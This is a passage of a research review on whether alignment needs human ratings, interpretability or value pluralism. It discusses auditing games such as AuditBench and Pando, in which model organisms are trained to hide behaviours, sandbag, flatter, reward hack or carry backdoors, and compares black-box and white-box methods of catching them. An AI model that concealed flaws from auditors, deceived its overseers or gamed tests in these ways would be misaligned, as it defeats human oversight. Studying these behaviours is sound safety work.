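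On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the three copies still differed in the expected order. In realistic chats, the copy that had read about good AIs behaved much like the one that had read about bad AIs. On agentic tasks, neither differed significantly on average from the copy that had read no such documents. OpenAI used one set of documents and one training pipeline, so other documents might do better. For now, a good score on two-option questions is poor evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

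In the same experiment, however, the models' scores improved on all but one of the chat tests as reinforcement learning went on, even though the rewards came from checkable answers and not from anyone's opinion. Human ratings therefore aren't the only training signal that can improve these scores, though higher scores don't make the models aligned.

### Four meanings of "human feedback"

All these systems do without something that people might call human feedback, but they don't all do without the same thing. There are four meanings in play, each broader than the last:

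- *Ratings*: people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developers train on the results.
- *Principles*: people write the rules, instructions or worked examples that guide the training.
- *Second-hand ratings*: a model that itself learned from people's ratings judges the outputs or writes the training text.
- *Pretraining text*: people wrote the text from which the model learned language.

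The table shows which of these each system used. A broad meaning of "human feedback" includes the narrower ones, so a system can be a counterexample to a claim only if it used nothing that the claim counts as human feedback.

| System | Ratings | Principles | Second-hand ratings | Pretraining text | Claim it could refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constitutional AI** | Yes, for helpfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmlessness needs ratings of harmfulness |
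| **SELF-ALIGN** | No | Yes | No | Yes | Alignment needs ratings |
| **AI feedback on PaLM 2** | Only to choose the rater's instructions | Yes | No | Yes | Alignment needs training on ratings |
| **Specification training** | None in the two added stages | Yes | Probably, through the models that wrote the text | Yes | Alignment needs ratings, if the starting model had none |
| **Alignment pretraining, base model** | No | Yes | Yes, through the models that wrote the documents | Yes | Alignment needs ratings |

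The last column assumes that each system really is aligned to the agreed standard, which takes separate evidence.

A method that collects no human ratings can still depend on them second-hand, which is easy to miss. Six language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the documents for *Alignment Pretraining*, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and the aligned answers. The companies behind these three named models use human feedback, so people's ratings of other models probably influenced what counted as a good choice. SELF-ALIGN shows that second-hand ratings aren't always needed, at least to reach the standard of an early chatbot.

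The table leaves out systems that use fewer human ratings but still use some. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, trained models on 3,000 human comparisons, and the result agreed with medical experts' preferences 78% of the time, compared with 73% for a conventional reward-model approach. The method is useful in fields where expert ratings are expensive. Its results could refute the claim that alignment needs tens of thousands of ratings, but not the claim that it needs some.

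No system in the table does without principles or human text. A chess program that learns only by playing against itself needs no human text, but a claim about language models doesn't cover it. People also had to specify the program's rules and what counts as winning.

### Has human judgement gone, or only moved?

People who think human feedback is necessary can accept everything in the table and still argue that it doesn't refute them, because human judgement has moved from the ratings to other parts of the process.

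They have a good case. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators often apply values that a project manager or client has chosen. Lee and colleagues' more detailed instructions for their AI rater resembled those that human annotators typically receive. If so, the AI replaced only the workers who applied the standard, and people still set it.

The aim of the training hasn't changed either. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, AI feedback replaces the probability that a person would prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x, written

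P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)

with

P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)

where ≻ means "is preferred to". One key question is then how well the second matches the first, and Jain and colleagues' point about checking an AI's predictions applies here too. If the AI rater is biased or overconfident, those faults can distort the training.

Written principles also leave a lot undecided. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests in which principles conflict. They found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the specification, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI resolved the conflicts differently. Something other than the text must have settled these cases. Defenders of human feedback can plausibly say it was judgement the models learned from people, through either ratings or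 pretraining.

How people write the principles also matters, including which explanations they choose to give. When Li and colleagues used a specification that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate from 20% to 12%, but explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

The principles may themselves come from human ratings. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn people's comparisons of answers, and their reasons for them, into a constitution. They also added principles taken from survey answers about how AI should behave. A developer could train a model on that constitution without collecting new ratings, but human ratings would still have helped determine what the model learned.

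Their work also shows why ratings are an imperfect record of what people think. In one example, a user complains in nonsense words and two answers politely ask for clarification. The rater preferred the longer answer because the other one sounded snarky and dismissive. A sentence about tone would have conveyed this better than the rating, which could easily be read as a preference for detail.

Critics of the necessity claim can reply that it was originally about ratings, as it was for Jain and colleagues. A lab deciding whether to pay for 50,000 ratings learns nothing from being told that people also wrote its principles and the text on the internet. Defenders who widen the definition of human feedback to include such writing should first give up the narrower claim that ratings are necessary.

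The amount of human input also matters. Replacing tens of thousands of ratings with 16 sentences is a big change, even if people wrote the sentences. Fewer than 16 might be enough, since Bai and colleagues found that using more principles made the rewritten answers more varied but didn't improve their harmlessness scores. They described their goal as making human supervision more efficient, and never claimed to be removing people from the process.

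The critics seem to be right that human ratings are not necessary, at least for tasks like summarising text and holding a harmless conversation. The defenders are right that if alignment means behaving as people intend, information about what people intend has to reach the system somehow, or its behaviour would match their intentions only by luck. But this is close to being true by definition, and it does not favour ratings over written principles.

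### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training needs less human input than most of these methods. It rewards a model for giving similar answers when someone rephrases the question or samples the answer differently, and it needs no labelled answers. In one version, the model writes three answers and trains on the one it assigns the highest probability. In another, it writes a draft, improves it and trains on the improved version, similar to the rewriting step in Constitutional AI.

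Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One flaw was sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong. To produce it, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on conversations where a user correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed the answer. Many then confirmed wrong answers too.

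Consistency training also reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs, and more often made it worse. It made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs, though the average score rose only from 0.003 to 0.113.

The effect of consistency training depended heavily on the starting model. In the base versions of Llama 3.1, it raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In the instruction-tuned versions, which Meta had already trained to be assistants, the average change was −0.2 points.

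Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grows because it is consistent. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, so training a model on its own most consistent answers reinforced flattery. Reward hacking took many different forms, and this training tended to remove it.

Africa and Mani attribute the instruction-tuned models' resistance to RLHF, which would support the claim that human feedback is needed somewhere. That may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate human ratings. Instruction tuning usually includes demonstrations of good answers as well as ratings, and either could have caused the resistance. The comparison also includes 70-billion-parameter models that they could afford to train only once per condition. A better test would make two assistants from one base model, one using human ratings and the other using ratings from an AI that had never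 learned from human ratings. It would then give both assistants the same flaw and the same consistency training. If only the first resisted, that would be good evidence that human ratings caused the resistance.

A lack of human labels doesn't by itself explain the rise in sycophancy. When the researchers trained models on their own single most likely answer, without selecting among several or revising anything, sycophancy changed by only −0.7 points. It rose again when a separate reward model chose the answers, so using an outside judge doesn't always prevent the increase.

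It seems more likely that these methods strengthen whatever stable habits a model already has. Earlier researchers applied two of the seven methods to ordinary models, which usually answered honestly when nobody was pushing them towards a particular answer, and the training reinforced that honesty. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the training often reinforced their sycophancy instead.

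If a method that uses no human ratings works on an instruction-tuned model, ratings from an earlier stage of training may explain part of its success. A convincing counterexample to the claim that human feedback is necessary therefore has to start from a base model, as SELF-ALIGN did, and its developers have to account for every later stage of training, including where the training text came from.

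A failure that starts from a base model is equally limited evidence that human ratings are necessary. It shows that one method without ratings couldn't correct, and may have worsened, a flaw that researchers had put in the model. A written principle against flattery, or a few hundred examples of politely correcting a user's arithmetic, might have fixed it. Africa and Mani advise developers to address sycophancy before consistency training, and suggest either RLHF or supervised training on good examples.

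## Looking for hidden misbehaviour with and without interpretability

People who call interpretability necessary usually mean that we need it to check whether a model is aligned, not to make it aligned. To test this claim, researchers have to audit models whose flaws somebody already knows, with and without interpretability, and compare what the auditors find.

According to the argument for the claim, a model trying to deceive its developers could tell them whatever they hoped to hear and behave well whenever it suspected a test. Its outputs would then look just like an aligned model's, so nobody could tell the two apart by studying outputs alone. Faking the computations behind those outputs seems much harder, so an investigator who can read the computations has a chance of catching the deception. The argument concludes that only interpretability can reliably detect it.

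People who say interpretability is necessary for finding hidden misbehaviour may mean that nobody can find a hidden flaw without looking inside the model. One clear success with black-box methods would refute that. Or they may mean that black-box methods find some flaws but miss too many to be reliable. To refute that, someone would have to say how many misses are too many and then show that a black-box audit misses fewer.

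### The dispute between interpretability researchers

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that this was a mistake, because people who reject black-box methods on the grounds that outputs can be faked don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Current tools reconstruct a model's activations only approximately, and models seem to pack many concepts into the same numbers, so there is always an unexplained remainder where something could hide. An investigator who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, just as a probe can miss a second copy of a feature.

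Nanda also thinks there are better black-box methods than asking a model whether it is honest. Investigators can have another model read its written reasoning, edit that reasoning so that the model believes it isn't in a test, or question many copies that can't coordinate their answers. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to be highly reliable against systems far smarter than people. He recommends using both because they may fail in different ways.

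He first presented this as an answer to Dario Amodei's essay on interpretability, then corrected himself after reading it more closely. Amodei had not explicitly said that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. So a successful black-box audit wouldn't refute the essay, though it might weaken the case that interpretability is urgent.

An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, is more hostile, arguing that for almost any safety purpose something else would probably work better. It says that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would most likely have played a part. It also quotes Evan Hubinger's point that a model might behave well around overseers simply because that is a good general policy, with no plan to misbehave until an opportunity comes up, just as a factory robot has no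 plan for a jungle. Someone reading the model's activations before then would find no deceptive thoughts because it wouldn't be having any.

In reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that a network could in principle hide deception that nobody could ever detect. It argues that networks produced by training are unlikely to work like ciphers, and that investigators may be able to recognise deception without understanding every neuron. It offers these as plausible stories and gives none of them a probability above 50%. These arguments are enough to answer the claim that interpretability can't work, but they don't show that safety depends on interpretability.

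A better reply to Nanda is that researchers mostly test black-box methods on experimental models whose outputs nobody has polished. AI companies work much harder to make a released model sound friendly, and this work may affect what the model says more than how it computes. If so, a released model's activations could be more trustworthy than its outputs, even if experiments on cruder models suggest otherwise.

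More recent worries are about models that don't write down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's team that interpretability "is needed for present-day safety work". One reason is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

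This is good evidence that one black-box method is getting weaker, but it doesn't show that white-box methods can replace it. The original argument works best for a tool that reads everything in a model, and the leading teams have moved away from trying to build one. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic.

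### Taking tools away from the investigator

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. If the organisers vary only the investigators' tools, the game is an ablation of those tools. Interpreting its results requires the same care as interpreting those of a training ablation.

In the best-known game with human investigators, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and gave four teams different levels of access to it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But four teams are too few to show which tools matter, because teams also differ in skill and luck, and a team can't replay the game once it knows the answer. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify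 models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. That fits the view that finding some flaws requires interpretability, though other black-box methods might have succeeded.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user. Others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

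The researchers installed each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal the behaviour, again in two ways. The milder training gave them examples of not confessing. The harsher training also penalised confessions, and those models confessed less often. With 14 behaviours, two ways of installing them and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 models.

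In every audit, the agent could chat with the model and write the model's system prompt (its standing instructions). In all but the baseline audits, it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if a judge model rated any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

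Three of the black-box tools were ways of getting a model to talk differently:

- *Prefilling*: the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model has to continue from them.
- *User sampling*: the model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- *Text completion*: the agent drops the chat format and gives the model a piece of raw text to continue.

Each tool had a plain version and a scaffolded version. In the scaffolded version, a second model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results. A fourth black-box tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated program that tests models in risky situations.

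There were five white-box tools. Sparse autoencoders break activations into features with readable labels. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two tools steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, associated with honesty in one tool and with confessing in the other.

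| Tools besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

### Black-box successes, and what lay behind them

The models that praised Anthropic researchers are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can find a hidden flaw without looking inside the model. The agent rarely found the behaviour with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one mildly concealed model and 14 of 16 audits of another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work at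 different AI companies and noticed the favouritism.

Some models criticised proposals to regulate AI whenever a user brought up specific legislation. In one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone. With the white-box tools, it succeeded in 8 of 16 using sparse autoencoders and 14 of 16 using activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion, so white-box tools weren't necessary here either.

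How much the tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. The easiest models to audit were trained on documents and then given mild concealment training. On these, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. On models trained on demonstrations with the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. When the concealment training was harsher, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points. The hardest models to audit were trained on demonstrations and then given the harsher concealment training. On these, no tool, white-box or not, beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

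The 58.0% success rate for scaffolded text completion is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has just trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well produce something similar when given a document to continue. The method succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A flaw that arose by accident would probably not come with thousands of documents describing it, so text completion may be less likely to reveal it.

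The comparison also doesn't show that white-box access is less useful than black-box access. The scaffolded black-box tools used a second model to write varied prompts, and the agent could give it hints about where to look, while the sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles worked from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. Black-box tools without scaffolding did no better than chat, so the scaffolding accounted for much of the gain. The agent never had a scaffolded black-box tool and a white-box tool at the same time, which is the kind of combination Nanda recommends.

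The investigator agent was also fairly weak. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time following up these confessions. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code to fit the tests. Sparse autoencoders found features in this model about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. A better investigator might have got much more from the same readings, so these failures don't show that the information wasn't there.

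### Models that give their reasons

An audit can make interpretability look more useful than it is. Finding a flaw with a white-box tool doesn't show that the tool was needed if a few simple questions would also have revealed the flaw. The experiment in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by controlling how well each model explains itself.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each case listed ten facts, and the decision followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give their real reasons, a third learned to give none, and a third learned to confidently give false reasons, citing only facts the rule didn't use.

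An investigator model, GPT-5.1, was given ten of a model's decisions and wrote down a rule that might explain them. A second model used that rule to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows how often the predictions were correct. Each decision is yes or no, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
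|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons, elicited by prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (white-box) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients (white-box) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Other white-box methods | 73.3–74.9% | 70.7–73.5% | 74.9–75.5% |

Gradients measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and relevance patching is a more refined way to trace which parts mattered. When the models gave true reasons, asking for those reasons worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they gave no reasons or false ones, gradients and relevance patching improved on the ten decisions alone by roughly 3 to 5 points. The other white-box methods, including sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, gave no reliable improvement.

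Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible investigator, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the model's reasons already determine its decisions, I is zero and no white-box tool can help. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. The zero on the left means that an ideal investigator never does worse with an extra tool, since they can ignore it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with honesty steering, so it was not an ideal investigator.

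Most of the white-box methods failed because they detected what the input was about and missed what determined the output. In a sample of 80 models, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only 2% in logit-lens scores. Logit-lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, such as a car's colour, whether or not that fact affected the decision.

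Even the gains from relevance patching may not have required white-box access. A conventional program listed the decision rules consistent with the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1% on the models that gave no reasons and 78.5% on those that gave false ones, close to relevance patching in both cases. But the program was built around the right kind of rule, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

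White-box access helped most when the investigator had little information. With only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching did about 10 points better than the decisions alone, and this lead shrank as the investigator saw more decisions. An auditor who can query a model many times has less need of relevance patching, so a claim that it is necessary looks more plausible if limited to auditors who can make only a few queries.

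Real models also differ in how readily they give their reasons. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to show demographic biases on medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, without directly training their written reasoning. They had an AI auditor investigate 163 models three times each. Black-box audits did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). White-box tools helped on racially biased models, but honesty steering made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

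### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

All these experiments used model organisms, and the way researchers make a model organism can affect which tools work on it. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the *Pando* models that gave no reasons and found that fine-tuning had damaged them. They were worse at ordinary conversation, and another model could easily tell their written reasoning from the original Gemma's. At least one kept answering with a single word even when prompted for its reasons.

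When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with a gentler method, much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, and changes in model quality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. *Pando* may therefore have underrated the logit lens by testing it on damaged models. Black-box methods may also have done worse on these models, because it is hard to question a model that can hardly hold a conversation. This evidence is correlational, so something else about the retraining could explain the logit lens's improvement.

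Planted flaws can also make interpretability seem more effective than it is. Fine-tuning a model on something narrow tends to leave traces of it throughout the model's activations. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. A flaw that came from ordinary training may not leave such traces.

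Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses from ordinary models and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

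The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw the original conversation, either alone or with access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models studied. The tools also didn't help when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, or after an AI agent had worked overnight to find better ways to use them.

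Opus 4.8 is a much stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, so a weak investigator is a less likely explanation here. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever the connection between them. The sentences describing activations explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

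This result counts against three popular tools, but it is weaker evidence about detecting deception. Karvonen and colleagues could only use behaviour whose cause someone can check by editing the prompt, and nobody needs interpretability for that because they can run the edit. Developers most want to look inside a model when editing the prompt wouldn't settle a question, such as whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a test without mentioning it. The experiment also excluded white-box methods that change activations, because using them would be close to running the edit.

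### False alarms

An auditor that flags every model will never miss a flawed one. All 56 AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the success rates don't measure how often it would have flagged a model without one.

A medical study did include models without planted flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using records from a large international trial. They made three flawed copies of each. One underestimated the risk for some group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an arbitrary jump in risk, for instance at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were flawed. It could send the models data on invented patients and read their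 predictions, but it couldn't see inside them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the study is closer to 24 independent tests, with 23 successes and a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest reversal. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two clean neural networks, but its descriptions of them were barely more accurate than those it had produced from queries alone.

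But it also reported problems in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. Across all the models, 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to matter, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. The planted flaw was usually easy to pick out, since GPT-6 Astra listed it first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. But on clean models, the first problem listed passed the test in only 6 audits.

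So a query-only audit can find nearly every flaw and still be poor at confirming that a model is sound. In this setting, a program can check many of the false alarms, because each is a definite statement about the model's predictions. A report that a chatbot has a secret loyalty would be much harder to check.

These models were also far easier to audit than a chatbot. They had 25 inputs and couldn't detect testing or change their behaviour in response to it. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a program written to look for them found all 24 planted flaws. The study therefore shows how well black-box auditing can work when the auditor knows what to look for and the model can't hide it.

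### How reliable an audit would have to be

The claim that nobody can find a hidden flaw without interpretability is false. Black-box audits have found many, including flaws in language models that had been trained to conceal them. A defender can reasonably narrow the claim to flaws that never show up in ordinary use, because people worried about AI takeover fear these most. Many of the AuditBench models misbehaved in ordinary use and concealed it only by denying it when asked, so finding their flaws doesn't test the narrower claim.

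Researchers have built models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, so they can test the narrower claim that finding such backdoors requires interpretability. If the trigger is a random string of 20 letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and no tester will guess it. A black-box auditor could still succeed if the model revealed the trigger, as some models revealed information about their training when they wrote the user's messages. A white-box auditor might detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger, unless the relevant part of the model stays inactive until the trigger appears. One black-box method that found such backdoors would refute the claim.

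The reliability claim has held up better. Nanda tentatively suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches 99.9% of dangerous flaws, researchers would need it to find about 3,000 independent planted flaws without missing one. Even a 99% standard would require about 300. The best black-box tool in AuditBench missed 42% of the time, and Liu and Yang's much easier test had 24 flawed models. The planted flaws would also have to resemble real ones closely enough for the result to apply to them.

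But no audit with interpretability has come anywhere near 99.9% either. As with the blue servers, the reliability claim is true but uninformative if nothing meets the standard. The claim would be informative if an audit with white-box tools met the standard and the best black-box audit, given equal effort, fell short. A black-box audit that met the standard would refute the claim.

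## Testing whether alignment needs value pluralism

People who disagree about value pluralism often want different things from AI, whereas people who disagree about interpretability at least agree that a hidden flaw in a model is bad. "Alignment needs pluralism" can therefore be a definitional claim or a causal one. The definitional claim is that a system doesn't count as aligned if it ignores legitimate differences in people's values. The causal claim is that systems without pluralism do worse on some independent measure, for example by giving dangerous medical advice more often.

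No experiment can refute the definitional claim, because under it, a system without pluralism is misaligned however accurate, honest and safe it is. People can still argue about whether the definition is good. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* defends it by arguing that a system is always aligned for somebody, to some degree and by some standard. That seems right, but it shows only that someone has to say whose values count, and they could name one person. For example, a diary app that does exactly what its only user wants is aligned for her. A defender can reply that most AI systems affect far more people, which is true, but the dispute is then about how to use the word "aligned".

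Papers in favour of pluralism often combine value judgements with predictions that could be false. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call pluralism a value in itself, which no test result could contradict. They also predict that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm.

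To test a prediction like this, researchers have to choose the measure of success beforehand. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later did great harm, someone judging by results could call that system misaligned, even though it did what everyone wanted at the time. Similarly, a believer in pluralism could wait for any system with a single value to cause trouble and then blame its lack of pluralism.

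### Three ways to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism. The table shows how a model with each form might answer "Should voting be compulsory?" It assumes a country where 60% of people say no and 40% say yes.

| Form | What the model does | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| **Overton** | Presents every reasonable answer | Explains that some people support compulsory voting because it raises turnout, and others oppose it because citizens should be free to abstain |
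| **Steerable** | Takes the perspective it is asked to take | Argues for it if told to put civic duty first, and against it if told to put personal freedom first |
| **Distributional** | Gives each answer as often as the population does | Says no in about 60 of 100 separate conversations and yes in about 40 |

(The Overton window is a term from politics for the range of views that the public considers acceptable.)

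These forms can conflict. A distributional model that gives one short answer at a time shows each user only one side, while an Overton model shows everyone the same balanced answer. "Alignment needs pluralism" is therefore at least three claims, and a counterexample to one may not refute the others. For example, a model that always answers no unless someone asks for another perspective lacks Overton and distributional pluralism but has steerable pluralism.

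Pluralism also comes in degrees, which makes its absence hard to establish. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which several language models rated how strongly texts supported or opposed particular values. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. This fell to 29% when the models ranked texts against each other instead.

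### What a theorem can rule out

If mathematics could prove that no method combines conflicting preferences into one fair target, nobody would need an experiment to show that a single target is unfair. A simple example is three people ranking three possible answers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | A | B | C |
| **Ben** | B | C | A |
| **Carla** | C | A | B |

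Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. A reward model gives each answer a number, and no three numbers can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no such cycle.

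Perhaps some rule other than majority voting would work. Suppose we want a rule that meets four conditions:

1. It always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, whatever rankings people submit.
2. It treats all people alike and all answers alike.
3. Its ranking of two answers depends only on how people rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. If everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the rule.

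Conditions 2 and 3 together require the rule to treat every two-to-one split the same way. If the majority side wins each split, Ana, Ben and Carla's ranking is circular. If the minority side wins, the ranking is circular in the other direction. A two-to-one split must therefore produce a tie. Now suppose the three people submit the rankings C-A-B, A-B-C and A-C-B. They split two to one on A versus C and on C versus B, so all three answers tie. Yet everyone prefers A to B, so the rule breaks condition 4, and no rule can meet all four conditions.

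The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a stronger theorem in 1951. It replaces the requirement of equal treatment with a weaker one, that no single person dictates the whole ranking. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied this theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to RLHF, and concluded that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible.

No data can refute a valid theorem, but a system can escape it by breaking one of its assumptions, and real training breaks several. RLHF breaks independence. As *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains, the reward model that best fits people's ratings ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives each answer points for its place in every voter's ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human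 Feedback*, have an example with 23 voters in which C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. But 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C, so B would win if A dropped out. (Two other well-known voting methods pick A and B, so a good deal depends on which method a lab uses, whether or not it knows that it is using one.)

A lab that trains on principles it wrote itself doesn't combine anyone's rankings. The lab is a dictator in Arrow's sense, and his impossibility theorem allows dictators.

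A model also doesn't have to settle on one ranking. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it could list several answers or vary its answer from one conversation to the next. Nash learning from human feedback can produce varied answers by training two models to compete, each trained to give the answer that people would prefer to the other's. With Ana, Ben and Carla's preferences, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. But Liu and colleagues show that the model varies its answers only when no answer beats all the others. If A beats every rival by 51% to 49%, the model always gives A. So a system can avoid the limits set by Arrow's theorem without being pluralistic.

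Other theorems support a single alignment target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes the idea, describes how some researchers appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Given certain assumptions about rationality, and measures of how strongly people prefer things, the theorem implies that a system's goal must be a weighted combination of everyone's individual goals.

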